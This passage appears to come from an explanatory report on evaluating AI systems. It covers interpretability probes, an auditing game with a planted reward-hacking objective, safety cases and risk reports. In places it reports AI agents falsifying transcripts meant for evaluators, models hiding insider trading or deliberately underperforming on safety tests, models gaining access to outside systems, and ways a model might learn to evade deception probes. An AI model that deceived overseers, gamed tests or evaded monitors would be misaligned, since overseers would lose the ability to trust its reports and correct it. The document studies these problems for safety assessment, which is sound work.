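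The same kind of test can show that an autoencoder feature affects a model's answers. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that when Anthropic amplified a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet associated with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in answers where it was irrelevant. Researchers found the feature with an autoencoder, but they had to intervene on it to establish its effect. A feature that can force the bridge into an answer when amplified may still play little part in ordinary answers, which researchers would test by turning it off.

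*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) gives an example of moving from correlation to cause. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, read lists such as "A red, B blue, C green" and had to prefer "blue" when B came up again. The model has 784 attention heads, parts that carry information from one place in the text to another. Erramilli ranked them by how strongly they attended to the right word, tested the top 32 one at a time, and chose eight.

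He then replaced the output of all eight heads with averages from other prompts. On 256 new prompts, the typical odds of the right word against the wrong ones fell by about 97%. Doing the same to eight similar heads that had attended little to the right word reduced the odds by about 16%. The attention scores had only identified candidates for this test. The result applies to prompts on which the model already gave the right word a clearly higher probability than the wrong ones, and the eight heads may not be the whole mechanism.

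Patching can also miss a cause. Given "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", the early language model GPT-2 small predicts "Bob" with the help of heads that promote the right name. When researchers weaken these heads, backup heads partly compensate. Someone who turned off the original heads and saw little change might wrongly conclude that they had no role. Patching may also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works. Taking replacement values from a real run is therefore safer than setting units to zero.

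An edit's average effect also doesn't show how much the effect varies. Two edits may both lower a score by one point on average, even if one lowers it by one point every time and the other alternates between zero and two. Erramilli tried to choose edits to GPT-2 small that would change its preference by a set amount on every prompt. Using average effects, Erramilli would have picked the best edit in only 3 of 30 cases, even if those averages were known perfectly. An assessor who patches the invented tool should therefore report how the effect varies between X-rays.

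### Finding a planted objective

Researchers can test these methods by building a hidden property into a model and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 and called it an *auditing game*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to write whatever those programs would rate highly, including things that users would not want.

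Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Marks's group had trained it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only black-box access, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to get the model to reveal its objective.

Seth and Sankarapu cite the game as a case where teams with interpretability tools outperformed a team without access to the data. But the three successful teams had both the tools and the data, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. A clearer comparison would need more than four teams, some with only the weights and others with only the data.

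A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Marks's group taught the model about the flaws partly through documents that described them, and a team searching the training data could find those documents. An objective learned from badly designed rewards might leave no such description. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise, and people who expect to find something tend to keep looking. The game is good evidence that deep access can reveal a hidden objective, but it does not show how often auditors would find one in an ordinary model.

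### How well probes detect deception

Seth and Sankarapu also report that linear probes distinguish honest from deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.999. The probes catch 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

These figures come from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. They trained probes on simple material, such as answers a model gave when instructed to be honest or deceptive. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with public weights, concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. The probes had not been trained on these situations, so they must have picked up something more general than the wording of the instructions.

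Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold to give a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary conversations that had nothing to do with deception. Honest conversations about fraud, or scenes in which a fictional character lies, could produce false alarms far more often. A bank that used a chatbot to discuss scams with customers would need to measure the rate on its own conversations.

The tests also covered one model that had no incentive to evade the probe. If a developer trained a model in a way that penalised activations the probe flagged, the model might learn to deceive without producing them. The researchers could label the test answers because they knew what information the model had. In real use, people often cannot tell whether a false answer is a lie or a mistake, so they lack the labels needed to check the probe. The paper concludes that the probe's performance was promising but not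 good enough for a robust defence.

Probes have also revealed other things that outputs don't show. Seth and Sankarapu describe work on a "refusal cliff" in reasoning models, where a probe detects an intention to refuse a harmful request, but the intention drops sharply partway through the reasoning. A tester who saw only the compliant answer might conclude that the model had never recognised the request as harmful, and choose the wrong remedy. But this is again a correlation, which doesn't justify calling the pattern an intention unless changing the activations also changes whether the model refuses.

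### Four checks on an internal signal

An accurate probe can still give an assessor only information that is easier to get another way. Erramilli's benchmark takes a single decision, such as which requests to block, and compares the outcomes when people base it on different signals. He recommends four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps.

The first question is whether the model's output alone is enough. Erramilli gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of requests for actions such as deleting a file. The user had permission for one request in each pair, but for the other, the permission covered a different place. A controller blocked the riskiest 10% of requests, sent the next 10% to a person and allowed the rest. Each mistake carried a penalty, which was higher for an unauthorised deletion than for an unauthorised reading.

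| What the controller used to rank requests | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing: it allowed every request | 5.01 |
| The requested action only | 3.18 |
| The probe's score | 3.33 |
| The probe's score × severity | 2.16 |
| A text classifier's score × severity | 2.03 |
| The model's own output scores × severity | 1.74 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.74 |

The probe separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. Ranking requests by the probe's score alone still did slightly worse than a ranking that ignored permission altogether, because it used up the limited blocks on minor violations. Multiplying the score by severity corrected this. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "block" and "allow" did better still and nearly matched perfect knowledge, so anyone who could read those scores did not need the probe.

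The second check is whether the input alone is enough to do what the probe does. In the same test, a classifier that read only the text did about as well as the probe. Similarly, the vendor might offer the invented hospital a probe that raises an alarm whenever an X-ray contains the portable marker. Software that checks the corner of the image could do that without access to the network.

Third, an assessor should check whether the signal is still present when nobody asks the model for a verdict. Erramilli used programming solutions, some containing working *backdoors*, hidden code that makes a program misbehave on a particular input. He trained one probe on activations recorded while a model read the code without being told to judge it, and another on activations recorded when the prompt asked for a verdict. If only the second probe worked, the request might have created the signal.

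Both worked, but which one worked better varied by model. The table shows the average number of backdoors missed when about 15 were present and the controller could inspect 2% of the submissions.

| Model whose activations the probe read | Probe without a request for a verdict | Probe beside a request for a verdict | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.65 | 3.94 | 9.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.95 | 2.18 | 9.05 |
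| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.60 | 1.98 | 9.05 |

The two Qwen models come from the same family, so even a new version of a model may need a different probe. In all three models, probes on raw activations missed fewer backdoors than probes on autoencoder features. This comparison is not entirely fair for Qwen3.5, because the only available autoencoder was trained on an earlier stage of the model.

The fourth check is whether the signal works in its intended use. When half of the submissions had backdoors, the two Qwen2.5 probes and the text classifier each picked 29 submissions to inspect, and all of them had backdoors. The difference in the table appeared only when backdoors were as rare as 1%. An assessor who had tested at 50% might have chosen the text classifier because it was cheaper, and then missed most of the backdoors once it was in use.

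The request-blocking probe failed this check in another way. It separated good requests from bad with a perfect AUROC within each type, but its scores were higher for some types than for others, so a single threshold for all requests was a poor choice. When both the operation and the format were new, the probe caught 29.2% of the unauthorised requests, while the model's own output scores caught 69.8%.

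Erramilli added some of the comparisons after seeing the first results, so they are weaker evidence than the ones he had fixed beforehand. The models are small, and the backdoors came from a fixed collection that nobody was adapting to get past the probe. He says a signal can pass all four checks without establishing deception, intent or hidden knowledge.

### Internal evidence after an incident

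In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to falsify the transcripts they expected an evaluator to read, but showed little interest in altering reasoning they did not expect anyone to log. Erramilli takes this to suggest that an attacker concentrates on whichever record it believes someone is watching, which could one day include the model's activations. Activations might be even harder for an agent to falsify, but the incident does not prove this.

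Internal access could also help test the investigators' conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A developer could restart an agent from a point just before it joined the attack and suppress the activations that represent the scorer. If the agent still joined as often as before, the scorer is very unlikely to have been the reason. If it joined much less often, the investigators' conclusion would have more support, provided that suppressing unrelated activations did not have the same effect. The developer would first have to find the right activations, and would then need many restarts because an agent may act differently each time.

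Anthropic's internal measurements did not settle whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would have behaved worse in its audits if it had not recognised them as tests. Anthropic could use the same method to investigate this by repeating the audits with the relevant activations suppressed, although a change in behaviour could also come from damage to other abilities that use those activations.

### The dispute over how much people can read

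Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that researchers, including himself, had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In 2020 he had co-written the paper that made one such neuron famous. The neuron was in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

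Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a pointed, V-like shape. According to Hindustan Times, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra cases matter because a good description should predict how the neuron responds to new pictures, and anyone can invent one that covers cats and cars after the fact. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

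He calls the general pattern *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron first responds to one thing and then develops related responses. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to words with "pr", strings of web code and some Bengali. thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's explanation that the strings, once decoded, were "pr" words too. If this is typical, a neuron's later responses would look like a random mixture on their own, and studying how the neuron developed would reveal the single idea that connects them.

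Cammarata supports the claim with figures from two models. In 2023, at OpenAI, he interpreted 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using newer AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of them have one main meaning. In Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "poles" (presumably a neuron's positive and negative values counted separately) have one main meaning and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand 2% to 4%.

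Chance explains little of the change in GPT-2 XL, since a random sample of 500 would usually be within about four percentage points of the true figure. The standard may explain much more, because "one main meaning" is an easier test to meet than an explanation that predicts everything a neuron does. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, and the models differ as well as the methods.

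In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and some of the essay's examples still look to him like mixtures of meanings.

His deeper objection is that a complete picture is hard to guarantee. A neuron that recognises pointed objects could also, in combination with one that represents socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. Labelling each neuron correctly would not reveal what the two do together. And if 3% of a network of a million neurons is unexplained, that leaves 30,000 neurons, and a dangerous mechanism might need only a few of them.

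Cammarata expects understanding to compound, as in a crossword, because each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing. He therefore thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to find a vague concept such as "deception" among unexplained neurons. Such understanding might be most of what safety needs, but he calls that idea highly speculative. The audit of language models is preliminary, and he has promised a technical paper with the details.

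Some of the most excited reactions came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people might remember the essay as "a major moment in scientific history". thezvi quotes an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer about it. Goodfire, whose business is examining models, has a commercial interest in the claim. Arora and colleagues' result gives the essay some independent support, because it also suggests that neurons are a reasonable place to start. But people may not be able to understand a description just because it uses few neurons.

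Cammarata hopes to read whole networks, but others had already given up on achieving this soon. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes his team's move from ambitious reverse engineering to safety problems in today's models, using test tasks to check whether a method works. Seth and Sankarapu present this as part of a wider retreat among the largest developers, with Anthropic as the exception at the time. They consider the retreat a loss for governance because laws increasingly require assurances that only a deeper understanding of models could support.

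The choice between these programmes depends on the claim being tested. To refute the claim that the invented X-ray tool relies only on the lungs, an assessor needs to find only one group of units that carries the marker's influence, and a practical method with a measured error rate is enough for that. To establish that the tool uses no shortcuts, the assessor would need something close to the complete account that Cammarata hopes for and Nanda doubts anyone can guarantee.

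## Weighing risks and benefits on the evidence

The invented hospital can decide about the X-ray tool without a complete explanation of how the tool's network works. It has to choose between buying the tool and keeping its ordinary queue, so it needs to judge how good or bad each option would be for patients.

Suppose its doctors agree on three invented values, each measured against having no tool. An urgent case that a radiologist reads early is worth 1 unit. An urgent case that the tool misses costs 2 units, because flagged images push it further back in the queue. A false alarm costs 0.02 units for the interruption. If the tool relies on the lungs, a year's use is worth

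450 × 1 − 50 × 2 − 950 × 0.02 = +331.

If it relies mainly on the portable-scanner marker, a year's use is worth

200 × 1 − 300 × 2 − 950 × 0.02 = −419.

Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the tool relies on the marker. Adoption is then worth 0.7 × 331 − 0.3 × 419 = 106 units on average, while refusal is worth zero. Each percentage point added to that chance lowers the average by 7.5 units, so adoption is worse than refusal once the chance exceeds 331/750, or about 44%. Nobody can measure the chance exactly, but the hospital only needs good grounds for believing it is below 44%.

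Over a year, the hospital would either gain 331 units or lose 419, rather than gain the average of 106. Doctors who could not accept the loss might reasonably refuse the tool at a 30% chance of it. The values are also moral choices, because the patients who wait longer are not the ones who benefit.

### What a process check is worth

Before deciding, the hospital could pay an expert to examine how the tool works. Suppose the expert's check catches 80% of tools that rely on the marker and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Of 100 tools like this one, 30 would rely on the marker and 70 on the lungs. The check would flag 24 of the 30 and 7 of the 70. A flagged tool would therefore have a 77% chance of relying on the marker (24 out of 31), and a tool that passed would have a 9% chance (6 out of 69).

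The hospital should buy the tool if it passes the check and refuse it if the check flags it. Across the 100 tools, this policy is worth 63 × 331 − 6 × 419 = 18,339 units, or about 183 per tool. Buying without the check is worth 106 per tool, so the check adds about 77 units per tool for each year of use, before deducting the cost of the check.

If the hospital would pay $500 to have one urgent case read early, a $20,000 check costs as much as 40 early reads and leaves a net gain worth about 37 early reads in the first year. If the tool stayed the same for three years, the total net gain would be about 192, because the hospital would pay for the check only once.

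The trial on 50 of the hospital's own urgent images is better value. It almost never confuses the two kinds of tool, so the hospital would nearly always avoid the loss of 419, for an average gain of about 126. The radiologist's time would cost $2,500, or 5 units. Waiting five weeks for new images would bring the total to about 27 units. After a clear trial result, the process check adds almost nothing to this decision. It becomes useful if the hospital sees too few cases for a trial or plans to buy different scanners.

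The trial also removes the need to sort tools into two kinds. If the tool flags x of the 500 urgent cases and still raises 950 false alarms, a year's use is worth x − 2(500 − x) − 19, or 3x − 1,019. This is positive when x is at least 340, so the tool is worth using if it flags at least 68% of urgent images, whatever it relies on.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented assumption changed | Average value of buying without a check | Gain from the process check | Gain from a near-perfect local test |
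|---|---|---|---|
| None | 106 | 77 | 126 |
| 5% chance of reliance on the marker | 294 | 0 | 21 |
| 50% chance | −44, so refuse | 107 | 166 |
| 80% chance | −269, so refuse | 0 | 66 |
| A missed case costs 1 | 231 | 2 | 36 |
| A missed case costs 3 | −19, so refuse | 134 | 197 |
| A false alarm costs 0.1 | 30 | 101 | 149 |
| The check catches only 50% of marker-reliant tools | 106 | 40 | 126 |
| The check wrongly flags 50% of sound tools | 106 | 0 | 126 |

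A check is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the starting chance is 5%, a flag raises it to about 30%, which is still below the 44% threshold, so the hospital would buy the tool anyway. If the starting chance is 80%, a pass lowers it only to about 47%, which is above the threshold, so the hospital would still refuse. With the original values, this check could change the decision only if the starting chance is between about 9% and 78%.

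The harm from a missed case matters as much as the quality of the check. If a miss causes 1 unit of harm instead of 2, the check adds almost no benefit, and if it causes 3, the hospital should not buy the tool without a check. An assessor should therefore estimate this harm carefully and not spend nearly all the available time refining the probe.

The case in the last row could easily happen in practice. In the experiment with watermarked cats and dogs, heatmaps highlighted the watermark almost as much in networks that had never learned to use it as in networks that had. A check based on such heatmaps might flag so many sound tools that the hospital would have to ignore it. To find out how often a check is wrong, its developer has to test it on tools whose shortcuts are already known, for example because someone deliberately trained the tools to use them.

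### Failure mode and effects analysis

The calculation covers only reliance on the marker, which the hospital already suspected. *Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a method of looking for other failures before they happen. A team maps each step of a process, lists the ways the step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- Occurrence (O) is how often the failure is likely to happen.
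- Severity (S) is how bad its effect would be.
- Lack of detectability (D) is how likely the failure is to go unnoticed.

Multiplying the scores (O × S × D) gives a *risk priority number* from 1 to 1,000. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies a version developed for radiotherapy to a scan that an AI model processes and a doctor then interprets. On the paper's scale, an occurrence score of 1 means a failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. A detectability score of 10 means staff would catch the failure at most 20% of the time.

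| Failure | O | S | D | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fails | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| The model receives unsuitable input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| A doctor misreads the data | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| The model is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

Mercolli and colleagues advise clinics that cannot examine an AI tool to give it high scores and put safeguards in other parts of the process. In their example, the model gets the highest score because the clinic knows nothing about its robustness. The model causes a patient to get the wrong treatment only if it is wrong and the doctor fails to notice. A *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a harm to its possible causes, would join these two conditions with an "and". Better checking by doctors can therefore make up for an unreliable model.

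This safeguard would not be enough for the X-ray tool. When the tool misses an urgent case, the wait harms the patient before any doctor sees the image. The hospital would need a different safeguard, such as a two-hour limit on the wait for unflagged images. If reliance on the marker scored 9 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for detectability, its risk priority number would be 720. The time limit might lower the severity to 4 and the number to 360.

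Mercolli and colleagues think that making a model interpretable can lower its occurrence and severity scores. Learning that a tool relies on the lungs gives the team a reason to lower its estimate of how often the tool fails, but the actual failure rate changes only if someone uses that knowledge to fix the tool or restrict its use.

They also acknowledge that the scores are subjective and that multiplying them may not reflect the true risk. A rare catastrophe scored 1, 10 and 5 gets the same number as a frequent nuisance scored 10, 1 and 5. A team should therefore look at every failure with a high severity score, even if its risk priority number is low.

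FMEA also leaves out benefits. A hospital could remove every failure of the AI tool from its table by refusing to buy it, but 450 urgent patients might then wait longer than necessary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar difference between two international standards. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include opportunities, while ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm. The researchers give priority to Guide 51 because they are concerned with protecting lives. The hospital can use the narrower definition to search for harms, but it needs the broader one to decide whether the tool is worth having.

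### Safety cases

A *safety case* is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe to use for a stated purpose in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965. It has since spread to other industries, including carmaking and healthcare. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced AI systems use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough.

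The hospital's case for the X-ray tool could be short:

- Claim: the tool leaves urgent patients at this hospital better off overall than the ordinary queue does.
- Argument: by the doctors' values, this is true if the tool flags at least 68% of urgent images and no more than 10% of the others, and the trial images were typical of the hospital's patients.
- Evidence: the tool flagged 45 of 50 consecutive urgent images, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%, and 20 of 200 others.

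Without the argument, a reader could not tell why 45 out of 50 is good enough or what would make that result irrelevant. If the trial had run in a month when the hospital saw unusually obvious cases, the evidence would be the same but the argument would fail. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline for an AI system because it places evidence directly under the claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting them.

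Their main objection is that many AI safety cases start too late. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not just because test flights did not crash. A safety case should therefore begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of use. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a way of approving a decision managers have already made.

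Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence rather than writing safety cases, which he thinks are bad for people's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant for collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This answers his complaint only if developers write the case during development, because someone who has to defend a finished product has a motive to look for evidence in its favour.

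Another advantage in aviation is that engineers can often predict how a design change will affect an engine. AI developers cannot yet predict nearly as well how a training decision will affect a model's behaviour, and better documentation cannot fix that. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

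OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes safety cases as one of the company's new processes. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to release. These changes partly meet what Feakins and colleagues want. But the company says that the requirements slow its releases and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers lose whatever benefit they would have had from an earlier release.

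### What Anthropic's conclusion rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can combine output tests with process evidence. One section assesses misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The third of its eight main claims is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this one.

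| What Anthropic relies on | How likely it considers such misalignment on this basis |
|---|---|
| Experience with its earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training processes of the models in question | Somewhat unlikely |
| Its alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

The two middle rows concern how training shapes a model, so they are process evidence. None of the four rows is enough on its own to justify "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how well they combine.

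A second check reduces risk only if it can catch problems that the first one misses. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem. Tests would miss the problem 25% of the time, a review of the training would miss it 50% of the time, and neither would ever flag a sound model. After the model passes the tests, the chance of a problem falls to about 6%. If the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, passing the training review as well lowers it to about 3%. But if the review misses every problem that the tests miss, the chance stays at about 6%, and the second check makes people more confident without reducing the risk.

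Anthropic lists limitations that could weaken several kinds of evidence at once. Its models might be better at covert action or recognise tests more often than it believes, or they might change suddenly as they get larger. The first possibility would undermine the report's opening claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. In the sixth claim, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if there were pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed, so much of its reassurance comes from thinking that such misalignment is very unlikely.

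*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an earlier trial of this kind of report, rated the risk from the models the company had released at the time as "very low, but not fully negligible". The August report rates the risk from misalignment as low, up from very low in the report before it.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR employees Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of the review's conclusions. The reviewers could find gaps in the reasoning, but they worked under terms that predate METR's employee-level access, so they could not check the underlying training records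 or test results, and readers still have to trust Anthropic for those.

### When AI helps with the assessment

Anthropic's report also includes a review by its own model, Claude. The review may catch mistakes in the argument, but a model with a hidden problem could have a reason to write a favourable review, and an honest model might share the weaknesses of the models it reviews. An assessment that AI helped to write is partly an AI output, so its readers need to know how it was produced.

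Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that two FMEA tables can look identical even if engineers thought through every failure in one and merely approved an AI model's list in the other. The second team may have missed hazards because the AI's list influenced what they looked for. Siddique calls this narrowing of people's thinking the *competence shadow* and describes four causes. Engineers adopt the AI's way of dividing up the problem, spend their time checking its list instead of looking for omissions, doubt any hazard it did not mention, and get less time from managers who have seen how fast the AI works.

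His example assumes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI model finds 65%. If the engineer reviews the AI's list, the first three causes leave 80%, 30% and 70% of the engineer's ability to find what the AI missed, and the time pressure leaves 60%. The share of hazards they find together is

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68.

The engineer would have done better without the AI.

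| Way of working | Share of hazards found in Siddique's example |
|---|---|
| AI writes the list and a person reviews it | 68% |
| People and AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| People do the analysis and AI formats it | 84% |
| A person writes the list, then asks AI what is missing | 90% |

Siddique chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them, so the ranking is a hypothesis to test. The 88% is also for three people, who by his formula would find about 88% without the AI too. He states that reviewing an AI's list becomes as good as working alone once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but his formula gives about 84%.

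There is some evidence for the general idea. Siddique cites an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The advice that follows from this idea is also easy to carry out. The hospital can have two people write separate lists of hazards before either sees an AI's suggestions, and keep the dated drafts so that an outside assessor can see which ideas came from whom.

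AI models also judge the work of other AI systems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that writes up a doctor's visit and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. In one set of tests, eight designs of AI judge were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. An assessor checking a list of hazards also most needs to find omissions.

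A judge can agree with doctors on most notes and still miss every unsafe one. Suppose doctors rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe, and the judge passes all 5 but fails 5 safe ones. It still agrees with the doctors on 90 notes. The judge's results can also depend heavily on its instructions. In one audit of commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instruction raised the share of possible errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

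Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want teams to fix the judge's model and instructions before testing it, report separately how many real failures it catches, and have clinicians read a random sample of the cases it passed. They also warn against using the same judge to improve a system and to approve it. If a team keeps whichever version the judge scores highest, it may select for errors the judge misses.

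An AI-assisted search for incidents can miss some of them. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained access to outside organisations' systems, after examining about 141,000 transcripts that AI agents had helped to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across the missed transcripts, which contained a fourth incident.

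Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. Finding those four is only limited evidence that the scan would catch others, because a scan that catches 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The four also came from tests built by the same partner, so the scan could be good at finding incidents like these and still miss other kinds. Anthropic could have learned more by hiding invented incidents of different kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the scan found.

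### What the report should state

Readers of an assessment should be able to tell what it supports and when to stop relying on it. The hospital's report could fit on a page.

| What to state | Entry in the invented hospital's report |
|---|---|
| The claim | Version 2.1 flags at least 68% of urgent X-rays from our scanners and no more than 10% of others. |
| Access | We could submit images and read scores. We did not see the weights or training data. We asked for results by scanner type and did not receive them. |
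| Evidence | The tool flagged 45 of 50 consecutive urgent images and 20 of 200 others. Two people wrote the list of hazards before consulting an AI model. |
| Error rates of our methods | The 95% confidence interval for urgent images is 78% to 97%. A second radiologist disagreed about the urgency of 2 of the 50. |
| What we do not know | We do not know which features the tool relies on, how it performs on other scanners, or how often it fails in ways too rare for 250 images to reveal. |
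| Conditions of use | A radiologist reads every flagged image first and every other image within two hours. |
| Events that reopen the question | The vendor changes the version, we change scanners, the tool flags fewer than 32 of 42 urgent cases in a month, or an image goes missing. |

The tool flagged exactly 10% of the other images in the trial, so its long-run rate could be somewhat higher than the upper limit in the claim. At 15%, the extra false alarms would reduce the tool's value to the hospital by about 10 units a year, which would hardly affect the decision. If the tool flagged only 78% of urgent images, the bottom of the interval, a year's use would still be worth about 150 units. The report should include this kind of calculation because it shows readers which uncertainties matter.

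A developer's report on a claim about deception would need the same entries, but some would be much harder to fill in. The error rate of a probe or a monitor is usually measured on models that researchers made deceptive on purpose, so the report should describe how those models differ from the one being assessed. It should also name any AI system that read transcripts or graded answers, and give the number of its judgements that people checked.

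The monthly figure in the last row can reveal unannounced changes. The hospital sees about 42 urgent cases a month. A tool that still flags 90% of them will almost never flag fewer than 32, but one that has slipped to 68% usually will. If the tool runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor receives the hospital's 50 saved images each time the hospital tests a new version. The contract should forbid the vendor to train on these images, and the hospital should replace them regularly. Otherwise, a later version may do well on the test only because it was trained on them.
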